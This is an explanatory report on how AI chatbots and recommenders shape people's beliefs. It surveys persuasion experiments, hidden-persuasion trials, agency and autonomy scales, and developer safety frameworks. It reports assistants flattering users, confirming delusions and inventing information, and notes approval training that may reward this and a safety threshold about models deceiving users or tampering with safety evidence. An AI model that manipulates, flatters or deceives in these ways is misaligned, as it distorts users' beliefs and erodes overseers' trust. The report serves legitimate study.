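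OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that about 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming. That is roughly 3% of the total, so most people probably still use ChatGPT mainly to ask questions. These figures are only a rough measure of exposure, because they count someone who asked for one recipe the same as someone who discussed immigration every evening.

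### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Two large sets of experiments published in 2025 found that chatbots can change political opinions. In both, the researchers had told the models to persuade people.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then talked to a model that tried to persuade them of a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed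 at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point, although many people fear this technique most.

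The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing.

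The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the researchers expected from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. The newer version's share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The two versions were thought to be the same size, so the difference probably came from how OpenAI had trained the newer one. A company could therefore make its assistant more persuasive for all its users through an ordinary product update, without intending to.

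The other 2025 experiments, by Lin, Rand and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* and concerned candidates in real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on Harris supporters. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*

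The researchers told these models to stick to facts, but the models still made inaccurate claims, and made more of them when arguing for right-wing candidates in all three countries. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the results don't depend on deception about its purpose. The results may not carry over to a campaign, where voters can end the chat.

In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. The models moved opinions by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. The models had a large advantage in replying almost instantly and at length. When the researchers limited a model to about 50 words per message and delayed its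 replies by about 90 seconds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

Most of the change wore off. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one chat of about 14 minutes is still notable, but a company or campaign that relied on it would need to get people to have such a chat.

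### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Researchers paid the participants in all of these experiments to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes and the assistant raises a political topic only when the conversation allows. They chose universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI.

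Researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and had them use OurAI for four weeks to become familiar with it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for eight weeks in August and September 2026. In one group, the assistant argued against the person's existing view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

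| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views on UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% range | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% range | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden persuasion had little effect partly because the assistant rarely had a chance to discuss universal basic income (UBI). The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, or about 80 in all. UBI came up in an average of 3.0 conversations when the assistant argued for it and 1.8 when it argued against it. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen UBI mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still never saw UBI mentioned.

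Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force users to debate it. A company that wanted to change many minds would have to argue openly, and regulators and customers would more easily notice that.

Scarce openings can't explain the whole difference. If the hidden arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. The survey's timing also favoured the open conversation, because those participants answered immediately afterwards, while others may have last seen a remark about UBI weeks before.

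The hidden persuasion pushed supporters and opponents of UBI in opposite directions, so the 1-point change does not measure how much one side would gain in a referendum. A company with an interest in the result would argue for the same side with everyone, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that this would gain any votes. The experiment is strong evidence against large hidden effects on a topic that people seldom discuss with an assistant, but it is less informative about topics that come up every day, such as health, shopping or how to word a difficult message.

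### Slanted help with a task

Someone who asks an assistant for help with a task may be exposed to a slant every time they use it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The slanted assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

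One possible reason is that people who accept a suggested sentence have, in a sense, made the argument themselves. Another is that they read more arguments for one side. The experiment shows that a slanted tool can influence its users, but it doesn't show that the writing assistants in actual use are slanted.

Velez and colleagues found something similar on the same subject before their main experiment began. They paid OurAI's users to discuss social media with the assistant. It presented social media favourably to some users and in a balanced way to others. Those who got the favourable view became more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. The effect was about five times that of the hidden arguments about UBI, probably in large part because everyone had to discuss the topic.

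A chatbot's answers can be slanted without being false or openly partisan. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending after talking to either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue in terms of particular values. The framing significantly changed the budgets they chose. The study was small and covered a single policy, and many people have no precise figure in mind for defence spending.

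Researchers had deliberately slanted the chatbots in that experiment. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which nobody had told the chatbots to persuade, yet reading popular chatbots' answers to simple questions about historical events still shifted people's social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) adds that this happened even when the question was neutral and the answer accurate. A summary of a strike or a war has to omit most of what happened, so two accurate summaries can leave readers with different opinions. Textbooks and encyclopaedias also have to leave things out, but a country's schools use many textbooks, while one model may write the summary for everyone who asks.

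### When people and models learn from each other

If thousands of people accept suggestions from the same assistant, their writing may become more alike, and readers may mistake the similarity for independent agreement. Developers may then train the next model on that writing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that this feedback loop can entrench false beliefs across a population and make people more confident in them over time.

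Its mathematical model identifies two causes, the feedback loop itself and people's excessive trust in the AI. For example, suppose weak evidence has led people to think that a false claim is 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A model trained on their writing gives the same odds. If people treat its answer as independent evidence, they multiply the two odds and get 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The next model learns from these more confident people. Over three more rounds, their confidence rises from 69% to 84%, 96% and then 99.8%, though nobody has found new evidence. People who realised that the model was only repeating what they had told it would have stayed at 60%.

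The researchers also simulated the loop. The simulated people's knowledge and values became less varied until they were locked in, and the loss of variety was visible before that point. This suggests that falling variety could be an early warning, but a simulation can't show how much real people trust their assistants or how much of their writing ends up in training data.

The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They found that the variety of concepts in the conversations fell when new versions of the language models came out, which they describe as partial support for their hypothesis. Lost variety is only one step in the process they propose, and the finding does not show that anyone became confident of something false. A new version may also attract different users or encourage different tasks, which would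 change the conversations without changing what anyone believes. As with recommended products, individuals might even encounter more ideas than before while the population as a whole has fewer.

### Harmful patterns in real conversations

Experiments on persuasion measure average changes in opinion, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

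The researchers call a person disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds: distorted beliefs, moral judgements that users handed over to the assistant, and important personal decisions or messages that users left to it. They rated each kind on four levels of severity. The levels for distorted beliefs were as follows.

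| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusions or invents information |

A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

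Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

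Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Some people would have several, so the number of people affected would be smaller. The calculation assumes that other assistants behave as Claude did in that week. Most of the conversations studied used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models.

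Rates this low are also sensitive to grading errors. In a test against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human's, so a "moderate" conversation could easily get a "severe" label. If the model wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first step lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would push the rate in the other direction.

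Delusions usually started with the user, who described a suspicion, asked the assistant for confirmation and received it, then returned with a larger suspicion. In some conversations, Claude told people that everyday events such as technical glitches proved that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, Claude wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

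The researchers found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because most people who regret following advice have no reason to tell the assistant. But the study had no comparison group, and some of these users might have found the same encouragement from a friend or an internet forum.

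In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model, and it may reflect a change in who submitted ratings or in how much people trusted AI. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its assistant to earn approval could make the problem worse, much as a feed that maximises engagement can promote posts its readers would rather not see. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers during training. Its developers had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

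## Whether autonomy scales miss a form of agency

Most autonomy scales give low grades to chatbots that only reply to their users and to recommendation feeds. Some researchers think these grades miss a form of agency, because a recommender whose training rewards watch time appears to pursue a goal. Agency is the capacity to act towards goals, and accounts differ on which other properties it requires. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that people also use the word "agent" differently, for software that calls on tools, software that pursues an objective over many steps and software that adapts over time.

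### What the scales grade

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by how much it leaves for its user to do. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant who gives feedback at level 3, and an approver who signs off on important steps at level 4. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only watch the agent or switch it off.

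As with the OECD's levels, a video recommender's grade depends on which act we judge. It belongs at level 1 if the act is watching a video, but closer to level 3 if the act is choosing which videos to display, because viewers can't take over the ranking and can influence it only indirectly, by what they watch or by pressing "not interested".

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, and they do not claim that their scale measures agency. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely enough to cover software. In their example, a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while a program with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

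*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades the AI's role, whereas Feng and colleagues' scale grades the user's. Its "consultant" is therefore the software, while Feng and colleagues' is the user. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each level and some of the risks it lists.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
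| 0 | None | Sketching with a pencil | No new ones |
| 1 | Tool | Looking for information with a search engine | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2 | Consultant | Getting most of one's entertainment from a sophisticated recommender | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3 | Collaborator | Training with a chess program | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
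| 4 | Expert | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5 | Agent | Autonomous personal assistants | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues clearly did not think a low autonomy level made a system safe, since they list radicalisation and targeted manipulation at level 2. Their table gives these as examples of possible harms, without ranking them by severity or estimating how often they occur. In the experiments on a copy of YouTube, a single session of slanted recommendations barely changed opinions.

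Other scales also put recommenders at the bottom or leave them out. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) places passive rankers at level 0 of a scale made specifically for recommenders. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) does not count a language model as an agent if it only recommends five films, because it gives one response and does not track a goal or choose its own tools.

### The same grade at any size

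Suppose a company tests a video recommender on 1,000 people, launches it to 50 million and later gives it a new ranking formula with a stronger effect (the figures are invented). In a separate trial, the software also starts the next video by itself.

| Version | Who starts the next video | Autonomy | Viewers | Average change in daily viewing | Total change per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Viewer | Low | 1,000 | 2 minutes | 2,000 minutes |
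| Launch | Viewer | Low | 50 million | 2 minutes | 100 million minutes |
| New formula | Viewer | Low | 50 million | 10 minutes | 500 million minutes |
| Autoplay trial | Software | Higher | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 10,000 minutes |

The new formula's total effect is 250,000 times the first trial's, but its autonomy grade is the same because the viewer's part in each decision has not changed. The autoplay trial deserves a higher grade because the software has taken over something viewers used to do, though its total effect is one 50,000th of the new formula's.

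Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, tools or operating environment. They do not discuss requiring renewal when the number of users grows, and a certificate that covers only autonomy would not need it.

Some researchers include impact when they grade autonomy, but they mean something narrower than aggregate influence. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores agents by reading their code, partly to avoid the risk of running them. Under "impact" it considers what actions the software can take and in what environment, so a program that can only converse gets the lowest score for actions. The code doesn't show how many people converse with the program. Cihon and colleagues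 acknowledge that reading code can't reveal feedback loops either.

### Three broader accounts of agency

Other researchers treat autonomy as one of several properties that make up agency. Their accounts are easiest to compare when applied to the same system, here a video recommender that a company trains by reinforcement learning to maximise watch time.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. The paper does not grade this recommender, but its definitions suggest the following.

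| Characteristic | Meaning | Video recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it | High, since engineers specify watch time but not which videos will produce it |
| Directness of impact | How far it affects the world without a person in between | Low for what people watch, high for what the app displays |
| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if its purpose were a measurable objective | High |
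| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another or look ahead | Depends on the horizon in training |

Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. A system can therefore gain agency in their sense while its autonomy stays the same. If engineers lengthen the recommender's horizon from the next click to the next month, long-term planning increases, but viewers still choose every video. In one of the simulations, the recommender with the longer horizon shifted its users' preferences more, but both versions would have received the same grade on an autonomy scale.

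A system can also be highly autonomous and still lack agency. Chan and colleagues give factory robots as an example, because the robots affect only the product in front of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is a system's power to affect its environment, and it depends on how much the system can change and where it operates. In a "mediated" environment, the system can affect the outside world only through people. The ratings in the table are theirs, except for the last row, which applies their definitions to the recommender.

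| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, answering questions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Video recommender | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 1 |

The recommender gets 1 for autonomy because it performs a single task automatically. Like AlphaGo, it pursues one goal through a complex sequence of actions and can do nothing else. Its efficacy is 2 if its effects are minor and temporary, and 3 if substantial and lasting. The experiment on X supports a 3 for at least some feeds, since people who had switched the algorithm on followed new accounts that kept changing what they saw.

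Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are inconsistent about reach. They leave the scale of a system's impact out of their efficacy ratings and mention it in a footnote as a possible addition. Later they write that efficacy rises dramatically when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users. Whether reach counts matters in one of their examples, which contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that makes trades worth millions of dollars. If the first adviser recommends the same share to 10 million people and 1% of them each invest $1,000, its advice moves $100 million.

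### Adversaries that people don't recognise

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, rates this kind of video recommender on eight dimensions. It scores high on goal-directedness and structural coherence, because training adjusts all its parts to serve one objective. It does fairly well on learning and flexibility. Its ability to coordinate actions over time is low to moderate, as is its autonomy, since it selects videos without supervision but only when someone uses the app. It scores very poorly on embodiment and on reflecting on its own goals.

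Crook argues that this combination is risky because the traits that help people recognise an agent differ from those that make it hard to deal with. People spot agents by their bodies, their self-started movement and their persistence over time. Fast learning and flexible pursuit of a goal make an agent hard to deal with, but they are harder to see. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another path, but someone who opens a video app gets no such warning and takes no precautions.

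In Crook's terms, a system is adversarial towards a person if it behaves as if maximising something that depends on the person acting against their own considered goals. A recommender that maximises watch time can therefore be adversarial towards a student who meant to stop at ten and is still watching at midnight, yet useful to someone who spends the same two hours learning to repair a bicycle and is glad of it.

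Crook's main example is digital addiction. The argument works only if the properties that make a system an agent contribute to the harm, and if people suffer more because they fail to recognise it as an agent. For the first claim, Crook cites research that links recommender use to excessive viewing, although heavy viewers also see more recommendations. Crook admits that the second claim is the most contentious. It is supported by studies in which people reacted differently to a system depending on how researchers described it.

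Recognition might not help much, since many gamblers keep playing even though they know the casino wants their money. A platform could test whether it helps by telling a random half of its users that software is choosing videos to keep them watching, then comparing how long each half stays. Crook suggests that a law could require such notices if they worked.

### Whether a system would adapt

All these properties come in degrees, which makes it hard to say where agency begins. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a sharper test, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe has an effect, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

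Their example is a mouse that can go left or right across ice to look for cheese. It slips and ends up on the opposite side 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse's chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that goes left because it has learned about the change counts as an agent. A clockwork mouse that always turns right doesn't count as one, although it did equally well before the change.

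Whether a recommender passes the test depends on what one includes in the system. Kenton and colleagues explain that a trained model usually fails, because its parameters no longer change and it would behave the same way even if recommendations had different effects. The training process passes, since it would then produce a different model. They apply the same reasoning to a thermostat, which won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. A platform that retrains its recommender every day is therefore running something much closer to an agent than a platform that trains one only once.

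Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering amounts to a special case of this test, and the training in their simulation passed it. Real platforms might or might not pass, and outsiders can't tell without access to the training process.

### Where the agency might lie

People who accept that a recommender has a large influence still disagree about what, if anything, in the arrangement is an agent. The candidates can be compared by asking whether each finds another route to the objective when one is blocked, and who chose the objective. Suppose a platform that wants more watch time bans misleading thumbnails, which had been an easy way to get it. A road layout is included for comparison.

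| Candidate | When a route is blocked | Who chose the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout | The road stays as it is, and drivers find another way | Planners |
| Model that is never retrained | It keeps favouring what it learned to favour | The company |
| Recommender with daily retraining | Later versions favour whatever else keeps people watching | The company |
| The company | Staff change the formula, the app or the objective | Its managers |
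| Company, model and users together | New rankings, videos and habits may restore watch time | The company, usually without asking users |

The retrained recommender finds another route, which supports the view that it has some agency of its own. The fact that the company chose the recommender's objective counts against this view less than it seems to. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, and notes that people set the goals of most current AI agents. The paper accepts a robot vacuum cleaner as a very limited agent, because the vacuum learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up.

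Chai and Railton also say that people don't usually consider systems that only predict or categorise to be agents. Their examples include image recognisers and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The model inside a recommender also only predicts, but the recommender as a whole displays something, records the response and adjusts, so on their account it is probably closer to the vacuum cleaner than to AlphaFold.

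A second view is that the agency belongs to the company. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the algorithms trading on financial exchanges carry out strategies that people programmed, so any society they form is a society of the firms that operate them. Facebook's ranking partly fits this view, because employees chose its weights and changed them several times.

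The comparison with trading algorithms is less apt for a recommender that learns on its own which videos keep people watching. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" deliberately, to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. A company can choose an objective without knowing how its software will achieve it, as with the program that cooperated in Krueger and colleagues' game despite its one-round horizon.

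### Firms, models and users as one agent

*The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) locates agency in the larger system that an algorithm and its users form together. It describes YouTube's recommender and its users as a "social machine", a machine in which some of the parts are people. Each user picks a video to watch, and the system uses these choices to decide what to show everyone else. No user is in a position to control the result. The paper places the intelligence in the interaction between the algorithm and the users, rather than in either alone.

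Cristianini and colleagues illustrate this with an online game in which two strangers see the same picture and score by typing the same word. The players only want to win, but together they produce accurate labels for a huge collection of images. According to research they cite, 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month. The participants do not need to share the system's goal or even know that it has one.

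This explains how a platform can get results that nobody at the company could have produced by writing instructions. But Cristianini and colleagues define an agent generously, requiring only that a system make its own choices, based on its interactions with its environment, and do better than chance at achieving some outcome. They compare the process to the "invisible hand" of the market, and many people would hesitate to call a market an agent. The users also have no way to decide anything together. If most of them wanted the recommender to stop maximising watch time, they would have to persuade the company or leave.

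Philosophers who defend group agency usually have more organised groups in mind. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that certain organised collectives can be moral agents and bear responsibility over and above their individual members. A company is a much better candidate for group agency than a company combined with its users, because it has managers, decision procedures and records of its decisions. Even a company's agency is controversial, and Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist.

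The remaining position is that a system can have influence without agency, as a road layout does. A new one-way street changes the routes of thousands of drivers but has no goal. Chronological feeds and many scoring systems fit this description. The American hospital software that predicted patients' costs affected who received extra care, but it would have produced the same scores if doctors had ignored them, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test despite its large influence. The road is a poor comparison for a recommender that the platform keeps retraining on its users' reactions, because such a system, unlike a road, changes to keep people using it for longer.

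Large aggregate influence is therefore not in itself a form of agency. The hospital score had influence with hardly any agency, and a retrained recommender with 1,000 users may have some agency but very little influence.

### Whether calling software an agent excuses the company

Critics worry that talk of AI agency gives companies an excuse. Chan and colleagues attribute to Leufer the argument that AI agency is a myth that hides the people who make the decisions. A platform that blames "the algorithm" for promoting a false rumour draws attention away from the managers who chose what the algorithm maximises.

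Chan and colleagues share this concern but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that attributing agency to a system does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system. They compare this to employment, where a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though it was the employee who acted. They add that people who rule out AI agency altogether will not notice when they are handing over their own agency.

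Comparing a recommender to an employee supports Chan and colleagues' main point, since a company that sets an objective and profits from the results remains answerable for both. The comparison is imperfect because a recommender can't share the blame, pay damages or go to prison as an employee can, but that is a reason to put more responsibility on the company. It is unclear whether the public would agree. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which people tended to hold developers morally responsible rather than AI systems, but the survey was about fictional robots, and a company facing a lawsuit would argue hard that it was not to blame.

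Harm can also occur when no individual has done anything very wrong. Suppose one team proposes a new ranking weight, another tests its effect on engagement and a manager approves it, and none of them expects political parties to respond by attacking each other more. List thinks that holding the company responsible can close some of these gaps in responsibility, and that his view supports corporate liability in civil and even criminal law. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List's work on AI, objects that an agreement to transfer liability to a group can fill such a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. For a recommender, these grounds are fairly easy to find because the company chose the objective and can measure the effects and change the formula.

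### What a correct grade leaves out

People who disagree about whether a recommender is an agent can still agree on its autonomy grade, because Feng and colleagues measure how much a system involves its user and treat agency as a separate matter. A low grade for the video recommender can be correct, but it doesn't show how much influence the recommender has, just as a car's top speed doesn't show how many people drive it.

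The omission becomes a problem when someone uses the grade to decide how closely to supervise a system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own AI agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. This makes sense for an agent that could delete a company's files. But a rule based on autonomy alone would require closer supervision of the autoplay trial with 1,000 viewers than of the new formula with 50 million. A company could avoid that by recording a system's reach and measured effects next to its autonomy grade, without first having to decide whether the system is an agent.

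## What AI safety frameworks cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and commit the developer to precautions once a model has them. All the main frameworks cover autonomy to some extent, but they differ widely on persuasion. OpenAI dropped it as a category in April 2025, Google added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, and Anthropic has no threshold for influence on the public.

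### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To estimate the most an attacker could get out of each new frontier model, OpenAI tests a version that has the best available tools and almost never refuses requests on safety grounds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any area needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

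OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could cause severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risk must also be plausible and measurable, it must have been impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a "model autonomy" category, which the company split up in 2025. OpenAI now tracks self-improvement, and it studies the abilities to carry out long tasks without direction and to survive and replicate as "research categories", without setting thresholds for them. Autonomy is still part of other thresholds. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, partly because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected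 systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion as a category. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its Critical threshold, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and said many of them need society-wide solutions. It now relies on rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

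OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion fails. A slow change in opinion is rarely an immediate harm, and thousands of deaths would be hard to attribute to it. But this doesn't explain why persuasion is not a research category, since OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Thezvi objects that the need for a response from society does not excuse the company from acting. Restoring the old threshold would do little about aggregate influence, because a model could slightly shift a billion people's opinions without being persuasive enough to convince almost anyone of anything.

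### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", in a way that could reasonably add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

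To develop tests for manipulation, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). They recorded people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to talk to a model or to a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour (Google DeepMind, 2026). They measured both how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* included a manipulation assessment of its new model.

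These tests are more relevant to aggregate influence than tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, because they measure changes in people. But they still study individuals in conversations, so the results don't show what happens when millions of people consult the same model for years and discuss its answers with each other.

If a model reaches the threshold, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally, and support that judgement with a "safety case", an argument that others can assess. Google also recommends protecting the model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It advises against more expensive security, because manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats and society can defend itself.

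Once a model has crossed a threshold, and only then, Google also considers its reach, since a small private release may be much less risky than a public one. Google deems a model below every threshold acceptable under the framework, however many users it has.

Google also classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. An unintended slant that an assistant acquired through ordinary training would not fit that definition well. The framework applies only to general-purpose frontier models, so it would not cover a conventional video recommender, even though Google owns YouTube. Google has other policies for less severe risks.

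### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. It sets thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, high-stakes use of AI systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend, and automated research.

The policy's misalignment threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive. The concern about manipulation under this heading is that a model might deceive its users or tamper with evidence about its own safety. The policy has no threshold for a product that changes public opinion.

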